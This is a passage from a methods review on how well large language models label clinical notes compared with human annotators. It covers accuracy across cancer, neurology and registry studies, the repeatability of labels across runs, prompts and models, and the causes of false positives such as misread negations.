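The model did about as well as the physicist, who uses the kind of notes oncologists write, and somewhat worse than the oncologist. With only 52 notes, the difference between the model and the oncologist could be due to chance. This reference is also flawed, because doctors sometimes change the plan after writing the note, and then no reader could get the answer from the note alone.

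Most published comparisons cover a single generation of models, which makes it hard to see how quickly the results change. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* (2026) covers three. The task was to work out the stage of a cancer from a scan report, meaning the extent of the tumour, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and whether it has spread further. Overall accuracy was 60% for ChatGPT 3.5, 74% for ChatGPT 4o and 82% for ChatGPT 5. Junior radiologists scored 77% on the same reports, so a comparison that stopped at ChatGPT 4o would have found them more accurate than the models. ChatGPT 5 took about 8 seconds per report, and the radiologists took about 90. It is unknown how ChatGPT 5 would have compared with senior radiologists.

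### Where the cancer is, and whether treatment is working

A model can match people on one label and fall behind on another from the same report. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) tested this in Basel with German radiology reports. Medical students and doctors labelled every report in duplicate, and a senior oncologist settled the disagreements. Five models that the hospital could run itself labelled the same 300 test reports. Under the plan the researchers had registered in advance, a model would count as "noninferior" if the data ruled out its being five or more percentage points less accurate than people.

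| Task | People | Best model (gpt-oss-120b) | Models within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a metastasis at this site? | 98.4% | 97.6% | 5 of 5 |
| How has the cancer responded to treatment? | 86.0% | 78.3% | 0 of 5 |

The first row makes the models look better than they were, because 2,441 of the 2,634 metastasis labels were "absent". A program that always answered "absent" would have been 92.7% accurate, only 5.7 points behind the annotators. F1 doesn't count correctly labelled absences, and on that measure the annotators scored 0.89 and the best two models 0.82 to 0.83. The published figures imply that gpt-oss-120b missed about a quarter of the metastases, while the annotators missed about 9%. Passweg and colleagues' margin is generous for a label that is nearly always "absent", but they describe it as a test of whether the approach deserved further work, not as a limit for clinical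 safety.

The models also tended to make opposite errors on this task. When gpt-oss-120b marked a metastasis, it was right 91% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators. Llama 3.3 70B missed very few metastases, but only 65% of those it marked were in the reference. Most errors by both annotators and models concerned the lungs and lymph nodes, which radiologists tend to describe in vaguer language.

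Labelling treatment response requires more judgement, because the reader has to decide whether a mixed or hedged description amounts to improvement, stability or growth. The models applied the growth label too often. When Passweg and colleagues reduced the question to whether the cancer had progressed, 70% to 78% of the models' "progression" labels were correct, compared with 97% of the human annotators'. This is a serious error because cancer studies often measure how long patients live without progression.

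People also found treatment response hard to label. The two human readers of each report agreed on only 76% of the response labels, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with either reader about as often. Two senior oncologists later reviewed the 64 response labels on which the model differed from the reference, without knowing which answers were the model's. They overturned the reference on 14 of them, which brought the model within the margin. The original scores therefore understated the model's performance, but the revised scores probably overstate it because the oncologists reviewed only the disputed labels.

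### Large benchmarks that scored no people

The widest comparison of models is a benchmark published in November 2026 by Mukherjee and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested 46 models on 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. They asked every model about 29 conditions in each note, one at a time, making more than half a million requests in all. These rows show the range of results, in percent.

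| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 76.7 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 78.8 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.1 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 75.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 15.1 | 100.0 | 26.3 |

The last model is tiny and answered "yes" almost every time. Because 15% of the reference labels were "present", this gave it an F1 of 26 even though its answers barely depended on the notes, and that score is a useful baseline for judging other low scores. Larger models did better mainly because they produced fewer false positives. GPT-4 erred in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2 in the neurology study, as it marked conditions cautiously and missed 39% of them. Models from different years, used with different prompts and notes, can evidently mark too many conditions or too few, so a team has to measure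 precision and recall for its own combination.

Scores also varied greatly by condition. For hypertension, the average F1 was about 93 for the Claude and GPT models, 80 for the Qwen models and 77 for the Llama models. For drug abuse, it was 76 to 77 for Claude and GPT, 18 for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The Qwen and Llama averages include many small models that tend to answer "yes". Only 9 of the 380 notes recorded drug abuse, so a modest false-positive rate produced far more false positives than true ones. Even the Claude and GPT figures for drug abuse are rough, with confidence intervals from about 51 to 90.

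The F1 of 0.72 is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 0.80 on the neurology notes. Almost all of the 46 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt did not say whether to count past conditions. The reference labels are also weaker. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, with a senior radiologist making spot checks. No note had two independent readers, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown.

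Some of the reference labels may be unreliable. The resident marked anaemia from blood loss in 53 of 200 notes, and the student marked it in 1 of 180. Patients at a research hospital differ from those at a general one, but the two readers may also have applied different rules, and the data can't separate these explanations. The scores therefore mix the models' errors with the readers'. In the neurology study, the neurologist's F1 against the adjudicated reference was 0.83, so a model that reproduced that reference perfectly would have scored only 0.83 against the neurologist's first labels.

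In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample of chart reviews, covering 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. They tried to reproduce the reviewers' labels for patients' other illnesses with models running inside a secure system.

| Model | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 |
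| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The larger Llama model again found about as much as the small one, with far fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues conclude that such models label well enough to be considered in place of some administrative data. This is a lower standard than matching the chart reviewers, whom they did not score, but it may be more relevant to a researcher who would otherwise use billing codes.

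Labelling single terms requires little reading. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues used software to extract 4,553 terms from the records of emergency patients with mental health problems. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist sorted the terms into categories, as did GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version). The model's agreement with the clinicians was κ = 0.77 on whether a term concerned mental or physical health, 0.62 on which of 42 mental health categories it belonged to, and 0.69 on which of 19 physical health categories it belonged to.

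Results again varied widely around the averages. GPT-4 Turbo placed all 11 terms about a patient's living situation correctly and none of the 11 about psychiatric side effects of drugs. It put 18 of the 36 bipolar terms under "mood symptoms", which is more a difference in where the category boundary is drawn than a misreading. These κ values have no human score for comparison, because the second clinician reviewed the first one's decisions instead of labelling independently. A language model had also suggested categories for the physical terms before the clinicians made their final decisions, which could have raised the agreement on those terms.

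### Registrars, study nurses and infection control staff

Professional abstractors are a more demanding comparison than students, because they apply long coding manuals every day. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* compared the output of five models with entries by certified registrars at a North Carolina health system, for 5,939 patients across seven types of cancer. The models received the official definitions and coding instructions.

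The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, had F1 scores of around 0.8 for tumour grade, stage and side of the body. Scores were only slightly lower for the exact site and lymph node counts, even though these have dozens of possible codes. The models did much worse on dates, matching the registrar's exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time and coming within 30 days of it about 85% of the time. Dates are often in a report's header data rather than in the text the model reads. Claude cost about 45 times as much to run as the other models, and its lead over gpt-oss-120b was often small.

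These scores don't show how far the models fall short of a professional, because no second registrar coded the same patients. Earlier research has found that the date of a prostate cancer diagnosis differs between registries, pathology reports and health records, so two registrars might well disagree on some dates. The researchers also gave the models only five types of report, which is less material than the registrars had. On the other hand, they chose reports from a window around the diagnosis date in the registry, and nobody would have that date yet for a new patient.

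In a Tübingen study, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026), study nurses and doctors had filled in 61 items for each patient who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The researchers checked these entries. Llama 3.1 8B filled in the same items from the German notes. Its entries matched the human ones 83.6% of the time for the 90 patients whose notes the researchers used to develop the prompts, and 83.8% of the time for 10 further patients.

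For those 10 patients, a medical physicist reviewed the original human entries and corrected about 7.5% of them, which were wrong or missing. The routine human data were therefore about 93% correct, compared with about 84% for the model. The physicist started from the human entries, which probably raised their score, and ten patients is a very small sample. Still, a project that used the original database as its reference would have counted some of the staff's mistakes as model errors.

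For the 90 development patients, staff had left blank 24 dates for the first rating of how well the patient was coping with daily life, although 23 of those dates were in the notes. Llama supplied a date each time, which counted as a mismatch, but only 14 of its dates were correct. The mismatches therefore reflected both missing human entries and model errors. A larger version, Llama 3.1 70B, did slightly worse overall, with 80% of its entries matching for the 10 test patients.

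A model that leans towards "yes" can be useful in infection control, where hospitals employ specialists to read charts for infections after surgery. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on this task at Stanford in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*. The model flagged every infection but correctly cleared only 69.4% of the cases without one. Using it as a first pass would have cut the specialists' screening work by 66%, but replacing them with it would have produced many false reports of infection.

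*AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026) also reports high agreement between a model and human chart reviewers, with over 90% less time spent. The model found one outcome that the reviewers had missed. As in Tübingen, the omission was discovered only because someone also checked the human entries.

### Two claims from 2024

Claims that models label medical text as well as people predate most of these tests. In *Large Language Models Provide Human-Level Medical Text Snippet Labeling*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Google's Med-PaLM 2 to assign diagnoses and procedures to short passages from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records. They called its accuracy comparable to that of human annotators, citing a precision of about 92% against expert labels. Precision alone can't support that claim, because a labeller that marks only the obvious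 cases can reach 92% while missing most of the rest. The passages were also short, so the model didn't have to find the relevant sentence in a long note.

The other claim came from Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin (2024), in *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors*. British psychiatrists and GPT-4 each labelled sentences from teenagers' Reddit posts for factors such as trauma, symptoms and suicidality. Both also labelled explicit denials, such as a writer saying they are not suicidal.

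| Measure | Two psychiatrists | GPT-4 and a psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| κ, problems the writer has | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| κ, problems and denials together | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on the specific problem | 0.35 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 matched the psychiatrists in the first row of the table, did much worse in the second and did better in the third. The paper's title reflects the first result. GPT-4 fell behind in the second row partly because it recorded denials that no psychiatrist would have bothered to record. For example, when one teenager wrote of having amazing people around them, it recorded that no parent had died. The second row is the relevant one for a codebook that separates "absent" from "not mentioned".

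Both claims are about models that were superseded long ago, and neither covers whole clinical notes. They are best read as early signs that the approach could work.

### What "on par" meant in each study

When Mukherjee and colleagues write that large open models performed "on par", they mean on par with commercial models, not with people. The table gives the best model's result from each study that scored both people and a model on the same task.

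| Study | Which people | Which task | Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hier and colleagues | One student; one neurologist | 17 findings in whole notes | Average F1 | 0.78; 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three lung specialists | Ten yes-or-no questions | Accuracy | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Hoxha and colleagues | One physicist; one oncologist | Site of radiotherapy | Accuracy with half credit | 91.3%; 97.1% | 92.3% |
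| *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* | Junior radiologists | Cancer stage | Accuracy | 77% | 82% |
| Passweg and colleagues | Students and doctors | Metastasis at each site | Accuracy | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Passweg and colleagues | Students and doctors | Response to treatment | Accuracy | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Nachbar and colleagues | Study nurses and doctors | 61 items on a research form | Share of correct entries | About 93% | About 84% |
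| Lorge and colleagues | Psychiatrists | Problems in forum posts | κ with a psychiatrist | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Models have matched or beaten students, junior doctors and a physicist more often than they have matched senior specialists. The lung study is the exception, and its questions came with unusually detailed rules. None of these studies scored a certified registrar and a model on the same charts, so it remains unclear whether models perform as well as professional annotators. The newest model in the table, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. The form-filling result comes from a small 2024 model and is little evidence of what larger models can do now.

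The comparison also depends on which notes are sampled. In the political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, experts agreed with each other far less on the texts where models disagreed. Almost any two competent labelers will therefore score about the same on a sample of mostly clear cases. A team that wants to know whether a model can replace its annotators should report scores on contested notes separately, and compare the model with the kind of person it would otherwise employ.

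## Whether the model gives the same label twice

A model's score against the reference comes from one run. A second run on the same notes may produce different labels, and the team then has to work out why. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a labeller gives the same labels on a second attempt. For a model, it covers four tests.

| Test | What the team changes | What a changed label suggests |
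|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Nothing | Chance in the choice of words, or rounding on the server |
| Later run | The date or the model version | An update to the model or the software around it |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the prompt, but not its rules | Sensitivity to phrasing, or a rule that leaves room for interpretation |
| Model swap | The model | A note that different models read differently |

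*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, which covers clinical cases, uses "repeatability" to mean agreement between runs under identical conditions and "reproducibility" to mean agreement between runs with different prompts. When a paper reports "consistency", the word may refer to either.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should give the same reply every time, the scores used to choose each word shift slightly between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

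Rounding alone would not make labels vary if the hardware always added numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order changes. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. A label can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. According to the Thinking Machines analysis, which Willison (2025) quotes, the varying load on the server causes most of the differences that users see.

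These differences are tiny and matter only where the top two choices are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In clinical labelling, this could happen with a note on which "absent" and "not mentioned" score almost the same. A near-tie earlier in the reply can also affect the label, because the model chooses the label based partly on the wording of the evidence quote or reasoning before it.

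Many current models do not run at temperature 0. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026. Suzuki reached each model by two routes, such as the developer's own interface and another company's cloud, making 14 combinations. Eight combinations rejected the temperature setting. Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. The other two, both routes to Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature 0, but on one of them the label changed on 4 of 70 requests.

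A team that runs its own model can remove this source of variation with "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Suzuki tested this on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, by sending several requests at once. With batch-invariant mode on, all 350 replies exactly matched the replies to requests sent one at a time. With it off, the label changed on 5 of 70 requests. The run took 18% longer with the mode on. Replies also changed with the type of graphics processor and the software's scheduling settings, so keeping a local copy of a model does not guarantee the same labels on a new machine.

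### ChatGPT-4 and the helmets

One early retest shows that a summary figure can be badly misleading. In late 2023, Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2024, *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients*) uploaded a file of 54,569 US emergency department notes to ChatGPT-4. The notes were on people injured on bicycles, scooters and similar devices, and the model was asked to sort the patients into "wearing helmet", "not wearing helmet" and "unknown". The "unknown" group included patients whose notes did not mention a helmet. The researchers tried three prompts and compared the results with those of a text search that used a long list of phrases.

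| Prompt | Time to prepare | κ with the text search | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: names the three labels | 5 minutes | 0.74 | 4,072 "not wearing" notes labelled "wearing" |
| Intermediate: adds four sample phrases per label | 15 minutes | 0.53 | 4,550 "wearing" notes labelled "unknown" |
| Full: lists every search term | 240 minutes | 1.00 | 29 "unknown" notes labelled "wearing" |

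With the short prompt, ChatGPT-4 assigned "wearing" to two-thirds of the notes that the text search had labelled "not wearing", including 1,594 that said "unhelmeted". With the intermediate prompt, it avoided that mistake but assigned "unknown" to 2,124 of the "not wearing" notes. Its labels came close to matching the text search's only with the full prompt, and the researchers had already built the text search by then.

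They then ran the full prompt in five new chat sessions on five different days.

| Session | Wearing | Not wearing | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 December) | 5,110 | 5,981 | 43,478 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (8, 12 and 13 December), each | 8,011 | 3,080 | 43,478 |
| 5 (14 December) | 5,111 | 5,980 | 43,478 |

In sessions 2, 3 and 4, about 2,900 notes, nearly half of the "not wearing" category, moved to "wearing". Some contained plain statements such as "w/o helmet". Among patients whose helmet status was known, the share labelled as wearing one was 46% in session 1 and 72% in session 2. A study of whether helmets prevent head injuries could have reached quite different conclusions depending on the day the notes were labelled.

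Yet Fleiss' κ across the five sessions was 0.91, which Burford and colleagues' scale classes as "almost perfect". The reason is that about 80% of the notes were "unknown" in every session. Each of the 2,900 unstable notes had one label in two sessions and another in three, so 4 of its 10 possible pairs of sessions agreed. Averaged over all the notes, pairs of sessions agreed 96.8% of the time, against 65.7% expected by chance, and

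κ = (0.968 − 0.657) ÷ (1 − 0.657) = 0.91

Without the "unknown" notes, agreement falls to 84.3%, chance agreement to 52.8% and κ to about 0.67. Burford and colleagues point out that the "unknown" category accounted for much of the high κ. Readers would have seen the problem immediately in a table showing how each label changed.

The researchers also read 400 notes themselves, and ChatGPT-4's labels matched theirs almost perfectly, with a κ of 0.98. But those notes and labels came from session 1, so the check applied only to that session and could not reveal what went wrong in session 2 the next day. Their sample included 100 notes labelled "wearing". In session 2, about 36 of every 100 notes with that label were errors of this kind, so the same check on session 2 would have caught them easily.

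The retest also weakens the comparison of prompts. The full prompt agreed perfectly with the text search in session 1 (κ = 1.00), but the counts imply a κ of about 0.84 for session 2. The other prompts had only one session each. Burford and colleagues suggest that the intermediate prompt's poor result might have been ChatGPT-4 "having an off day", and they cannot rule that out with their design. Because they ran only one session per day, they also cannot separate the effect of the day from ordinary variation between runs.

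Nobody has established why the labels switched. Three sessions gave identical labels for all 54,569 notes, so the errors were not random. ChatGPT-4 could have failed in two very different ways, either while reading each note or while running a program to search the file. Neither the article nor *Mr. Robot Hallucinates*, an account of the project from the researchers' own institution, the Columbia Population Research Center, shows which happened.

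The study is now out of date as an assessment of language models. In Columbia Mailman School's *Artificial Intelligence Can Not Yet Reliably Read and Extract Information*, the study's senior author, Andrew Rundle, limits the finding to ChatGPT-4 "at the time we used" it. Teams now usually send one note per request to a named version of a model, rather than a whole file to a chat window. The arithmetic of κ and the limits of the hand check still apply.

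### Repeat runs since then

The most consistent labels come from a narrow task. Shrestha had GPT-4o-mini judge whether 200 pairs of shop listings matched, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The model agreed with itself 99.7% of the time on average, and its answer changed between runs for only two pairs. However, the question had two possible answers, and the non-matching pairs were random combinations of products, most of which would be easy to tell apart. Shrestha warns against expecting the same consistency on more subjective tasks.

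When there are more categories, a model's label can change in more ways between runs. In *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, Cohen, Yu and McDougal (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 5,133 files of neuroscience code by the type of cell mechanism they simulate, with 19 possible labels. About 4.6% of the files got a different label on a repeat run.

Repeatable labels can still be wrong. In Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, four models from 2025 or earlier scored 122 summaries of patients that medical students had written. Each model scored them five times at temperature 0 on six criteria, such as whether the summary was factually accurate. With no worked examples or instruction to reason, the results were:

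| Model | Fleiss' κ across five runs | Scores that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same scores in all five runs, but Mistral Large was right more often, so repeatability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. Adding worked examples or an instruction to reason raised GPT-4o's κ to at least 0.92. All five runs took place within an hour or two, so they don't show whether scores change from day to day.

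Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. Suzuki asked models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement, with the labels "satisfied", "not satisfied" and "cannot determine", and sent each request five times in a day. GPT-6 Astra's label changed at least once on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI and on 10 through Microsoft's cloud. Claude Opus 5.5's changed on 11 through Anthropic and on 10 through Amazon's cloud. The chance that any two runs of the same request gave different labels was lower, between 5% and 8% for these two models.

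The documents were 12,000 to 500,000 characters long, so most requests were far longer than a clinic note, and a short note may give steadier labels. Suzuki also has an interest in the outcome, because he or she built a system to avoid such variation. But checking whether a label had changed required no human judgement.

Suzuki reduced the models' reasoning in the eight combinations that allowed it. The number of requests with a changed label rose in seven of them, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's own service.

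Claude Opus 5.5 cited a different passage as evidence on 23 of the 70 requests through Anthropic, about twice as often as it changed its label. A project that stores evidence quotes for later checking should therefore save each quote with the label from the same run.

### Another day, another version

Suzuki repeated all five runs the following day. For 13 of the 14 combinations of model and access route, labels differed no more between days than within a day. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, through both Google's own interface and its cloud platform, so the count of 13 is correct only if those two routes are treated as one case.

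Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every request. On the second day, its label changed for one or two requests, depending on the route, although the model's name was the same. Testing on a single day would have missed these changes.

The provider used to access a model can also affect how consistent its answers are. With the same version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages when repeated on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic and on 1 through Amazon. Its label changed on 4 requests through Anthropic and none through Amazon, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

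A general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time, so researchers should request and report a dated version. Stadler and colleagues, for example, name the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends recording the prompts, the settings and the time of each request, and considering a local model where reproducibility matters most. Suzuki's results are a reason to record the route as well.

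Even when a registry uses a dated model version, the provider can still change its hardware and software. A registry that labels notes for years can relabel the same set of test notes every month and before any change of version. If more labels change than on an ordinary repeat run, someone should read the notes whose labels changed before the new labels go into the database.

### The same meaning in other words

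A paraphrase test rewords the prompt but keeps the labelling rules the same. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for a task that stands in for social-science labelling. The model had to label 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a place or a number. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. The best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question". For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was 39% to 76%.

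Both of those prompts named the six answer types without defining them, so they didn't specify where one type ended and the next began. A full codebook makes those boundaries clearer, and both models are small and now old. On the other hand, one person wrote all 20 prompts, and Liu expects that prompts by different researchers would vary more.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the texts being labelled. Nakamura and colleagues ran 64 prompts per model and measured how evenly each text's labels split between 0 and 1. The split was generally more even for texts that people also disagreed about, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. A label that changes with the wording is therefore a reason to reread the note, and perhaps the codebook, before concluding that the prompt is at fault.

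### A different model

Cohen and colleagues' study is useful because it puts three of the tests side by side on the same files.

| Comparison | Files with a different label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, same prompt again | 4.6% |
| Same model, with and without labelling guidelines in the prompt | 8% to 9% |
| GPT-5.2 and a smaller GPT model | 11.4% to 13.6% |

The repeat run is the baseline for the other rows, since some labels would have changed on a rerun anyway. The second row measures more than the effect of paraphrasing, because the guidelines also added information. Changing the model had the largest effect, as Murin also found with discharge summaries.

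GPT-5.2 and the smaller model also disagreed more often on files that human annotators had labelled with less confidence. They agreed on 90.3% of the high-confidence files and 79.7% of the others. Repeat runs of GPT-5.2 agreed with each other at nearly the same rate on both groups, 95.3% and 94.4%. A team looking for ambiguous notes would probably learn more from running a second model once than from running the same model twice.

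### Designing a retest

A retest should change one thing at a time. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as the prompt's phrasing and the model shifted results on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend deciding in advance how many prompts, repeat runs and models to use. For clinical notes, a modest design would be three runs on one day and three a week later, then one run with each of two paraphrased prompts and one with another model.

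The sample needs enough notes with each finding. Otherwise, notes where the finding is clearly absent, which are easy to label consistently, will mask the changes, as the "unknown" notes did in the helmet study. The sample also needs to be large. If no label changes on 70 notes, the true share of unstable notes could still be as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 notes with no changes.

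For each category, the team should report how many labels changed and from what to what. It should also calculate the study's main result separately for each run. The helmet study would then have reported 46% beside 72%, which readers can understand without knowing what κ is.

Repeat runs also matter when comparing prompts. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4's main score was 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 in three identical rounds, so a new prompt that scored four points higher in a single round might be no better than the old one.

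### What a majority vote can repair

If labels vary between runs, a team can run the prompt several times and keep the most common label. How much this helps depends on how often the model mislabels a given note. The figures in the table apply when there are two possible labels and errors are independent between runs.

| Chance of an error in one run | Majority of three runs | Majority of five runs |
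|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Taking the majority label from several runs corrects occasional errors, does little for borderline notes, and increases errors on notes that the model labels wrongly more often than not. Its effect can therefore differ greatly between two models that each get 10% of labels wrong. Five runs remove nearly all the errors if every note has a 10% chance of being mislabelled on each run, but none if the model always mislabels the same tenth of the notes.

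Shrestha's model was close to the second case. A vote over five runs had an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.969 for a single run at temperature 0, at five times the cost. In the helmet study, a vote over the five sessions would have labelled about 2,900 patients without helmets as wearing one, because three sessions contained the same mistake. Sessions 1 and 5 had labelled those patients correctly.

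Voting across different wordings can help more, because it also averages out the effects of phrasing. When Liu combined prompts in groups of ten for the question task, accuracy rose by about 9% over a single prompt. Average agreement between the groups' votes was 0.95, compared with 0.71 between single prompts. The agreement figure is probably too high, since all the groups were drawn from the same 20 prompts and could share members. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce an error that most of the prompts produce, and calls this "stubborn consistency".

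Using several models does not guarantee independent errors either. Cohen and colleagues tested two GPT models, each with and without guidelines, on 253 files that people had labelled. Of the 49 files that at least one of the four combinations got wrong, all four got 22 wrong, so voting could not have corrected those. A conventional classifier, trained partly on simulations of how each mechanism behaves, was less accurate overall but labelled 9 of the 22 correctly.

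## False findings and where they come from

The right fix for a false positive depends on its cause. A rule against counting old problems won't stop the model from misreading a "no", and if the human readers missed the finding, the model needs no correction. Hier and colleagues reviewed the 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had marked in the multiple sclerosis notes but that were not in the reference, and sorted them by cause. The first example in this table is made up, and the others come from their review.

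| Cause | Example | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Tremor, in a note that never mentions one | 0 | Require a quote and check that the note contains it |
| Misread negation, or a symptom that has gone | "No ataxia", marked as ataxia | 16 | Have the model copy the whole sentence before it picks a label |
| Old problem taken as current | "Depression in past", marked as a psychiatric symptom | 6 | State the period in the codebook, or add a label for past problems |
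| Inference from a drug | "Baclofen prescribed", marked as spasticity | 4 | List the drugs that count, or give the drug its own item |
| Inference from other weak evidence | "On waiting list for therapist", marked as a psychiatric symptom | 12 | Specify what the note has to state |
| Probably correct, but missing from the reference | "Spastic paraparesis", marked as weakness and spasticity | 45 | Leave the prompt alone and recheck the reference |

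### What the review does to the score

GPT-5.2 marked 345 findings, and 262 of them were in the reference, so its precision pooled over all 17 categories was 76% (262 ÷ 345). If all 45 "likely valid" findings were correct, precision would be 89% (307 ÷ 345), and 38 of the model's findings would be wrong.

The 89% figure is an upper estimate. The reviewers saw the model's own quote when they judged each label, and a passage already picked out as evidence of weakness is easy to read that way. Hier and colleagues do not describe blinding the reviewers to the source of the labels. A neurologist who read the whole note without knowing who had marked what might accept fewer than 45.

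The review also covered only the findings that GPT-5.2 marked and the reference did not. It left out the 22 findings that GPT-5.2 missed, because the model had supplied no quotes for them, so the review cannot be used to correct recall or F1. It also left out the 262 findings on which the model and the reference agreed. The reference wrongly omitted 45 findings, so it may also wrongly include a few, and any of those that GPT-5.2 also marked would lower the 89%.

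If the 45 findings are valid, the reference should contain 329 findings instead of 284, and the human annotators' scores need correcting too. The neurologist found 227 of the original 284, a recall of 80%, and marked 15 findings that the reference left out. With the larger reference, the neurologist's recall would fall to between 69% (if none of those 15 are among the 45) and 74% (if all of them are).

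### Negation and time

The model misread a negation in 16 of the 38 findings that look like real errors. This is surprising for a model from December 2025, because phrases like "No ataxia" are very simple and hand-written rules could handle them in 2007. ChatGPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with "w/o helmet" in 2023.

The reply format may partly explain the negation errors. Hier and colleagues list the label before the evidence, so GPT-5.2 may have chosen "present" before it copied out "No ataxia". Nobody has tested this explanation on these notes, but a team could easily check it by reversing the order on its development notes and counting the negation errors again.

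A program can also search the quotes for words such as "no", "denies" and "without" and send the matches to a person. Some of the flagged labels will be right, but each takes only seconds to check. For example, "can no longer walk without a cane" contains two of these words and does describe a gait impairment.

Errors about time are harder to catch, because the note often doesn't give a date. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) had eight open models label 859 discharge summaries from a Sydney hospital. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best overall. It was right 99% of the time when it marked a patient as having ever injected drugs, but only 56% of the time when it marked the injecting as current, meaning within the past 30 days. All 71 of its false positives for current injecting came from summaries that did not explicitly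 mention current use.

The published figures also imply that Llama 3.3 marked about 160 patients as currently injecting but only about 120 as injecting at all, so at least 40 or so patients must have had contradictory labels. A program can find such contradictions from the labels alone, but a person still has to decide which label is wrong. Adding "time not stated" to the codebook as an answer can help, because the model then does not have to choose between past and current when the summary gives no date.

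### Inference from drugs and symptoms

In the same study, Llama 3.3 was less accurate at identifying drug use when doctors also prescribe the drug. It was right 97% of the time when it marked use of heroin, which Australian doctors do not prescribe, and 27% of the time when it marked misuse of prescription opioids. Of the false positives for opioids, 27 were patients who took them for pain. Another 24 false positives came from prescribed or past use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The model had identified the drug names correctly, but the label also required misuse, which the summaries did not record. One reviewer assigned the reference labels and analysed the errors, so these counts depend on a single person's judgement.

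A model can infer a finding from much weaker evidence than a drug name. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, one item used to score the risk of blood clots was whether the patient had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours. The record did not describe the patient's activity, but the model inferred bed rest from "elevation of the affected limb" and a limb dressing.

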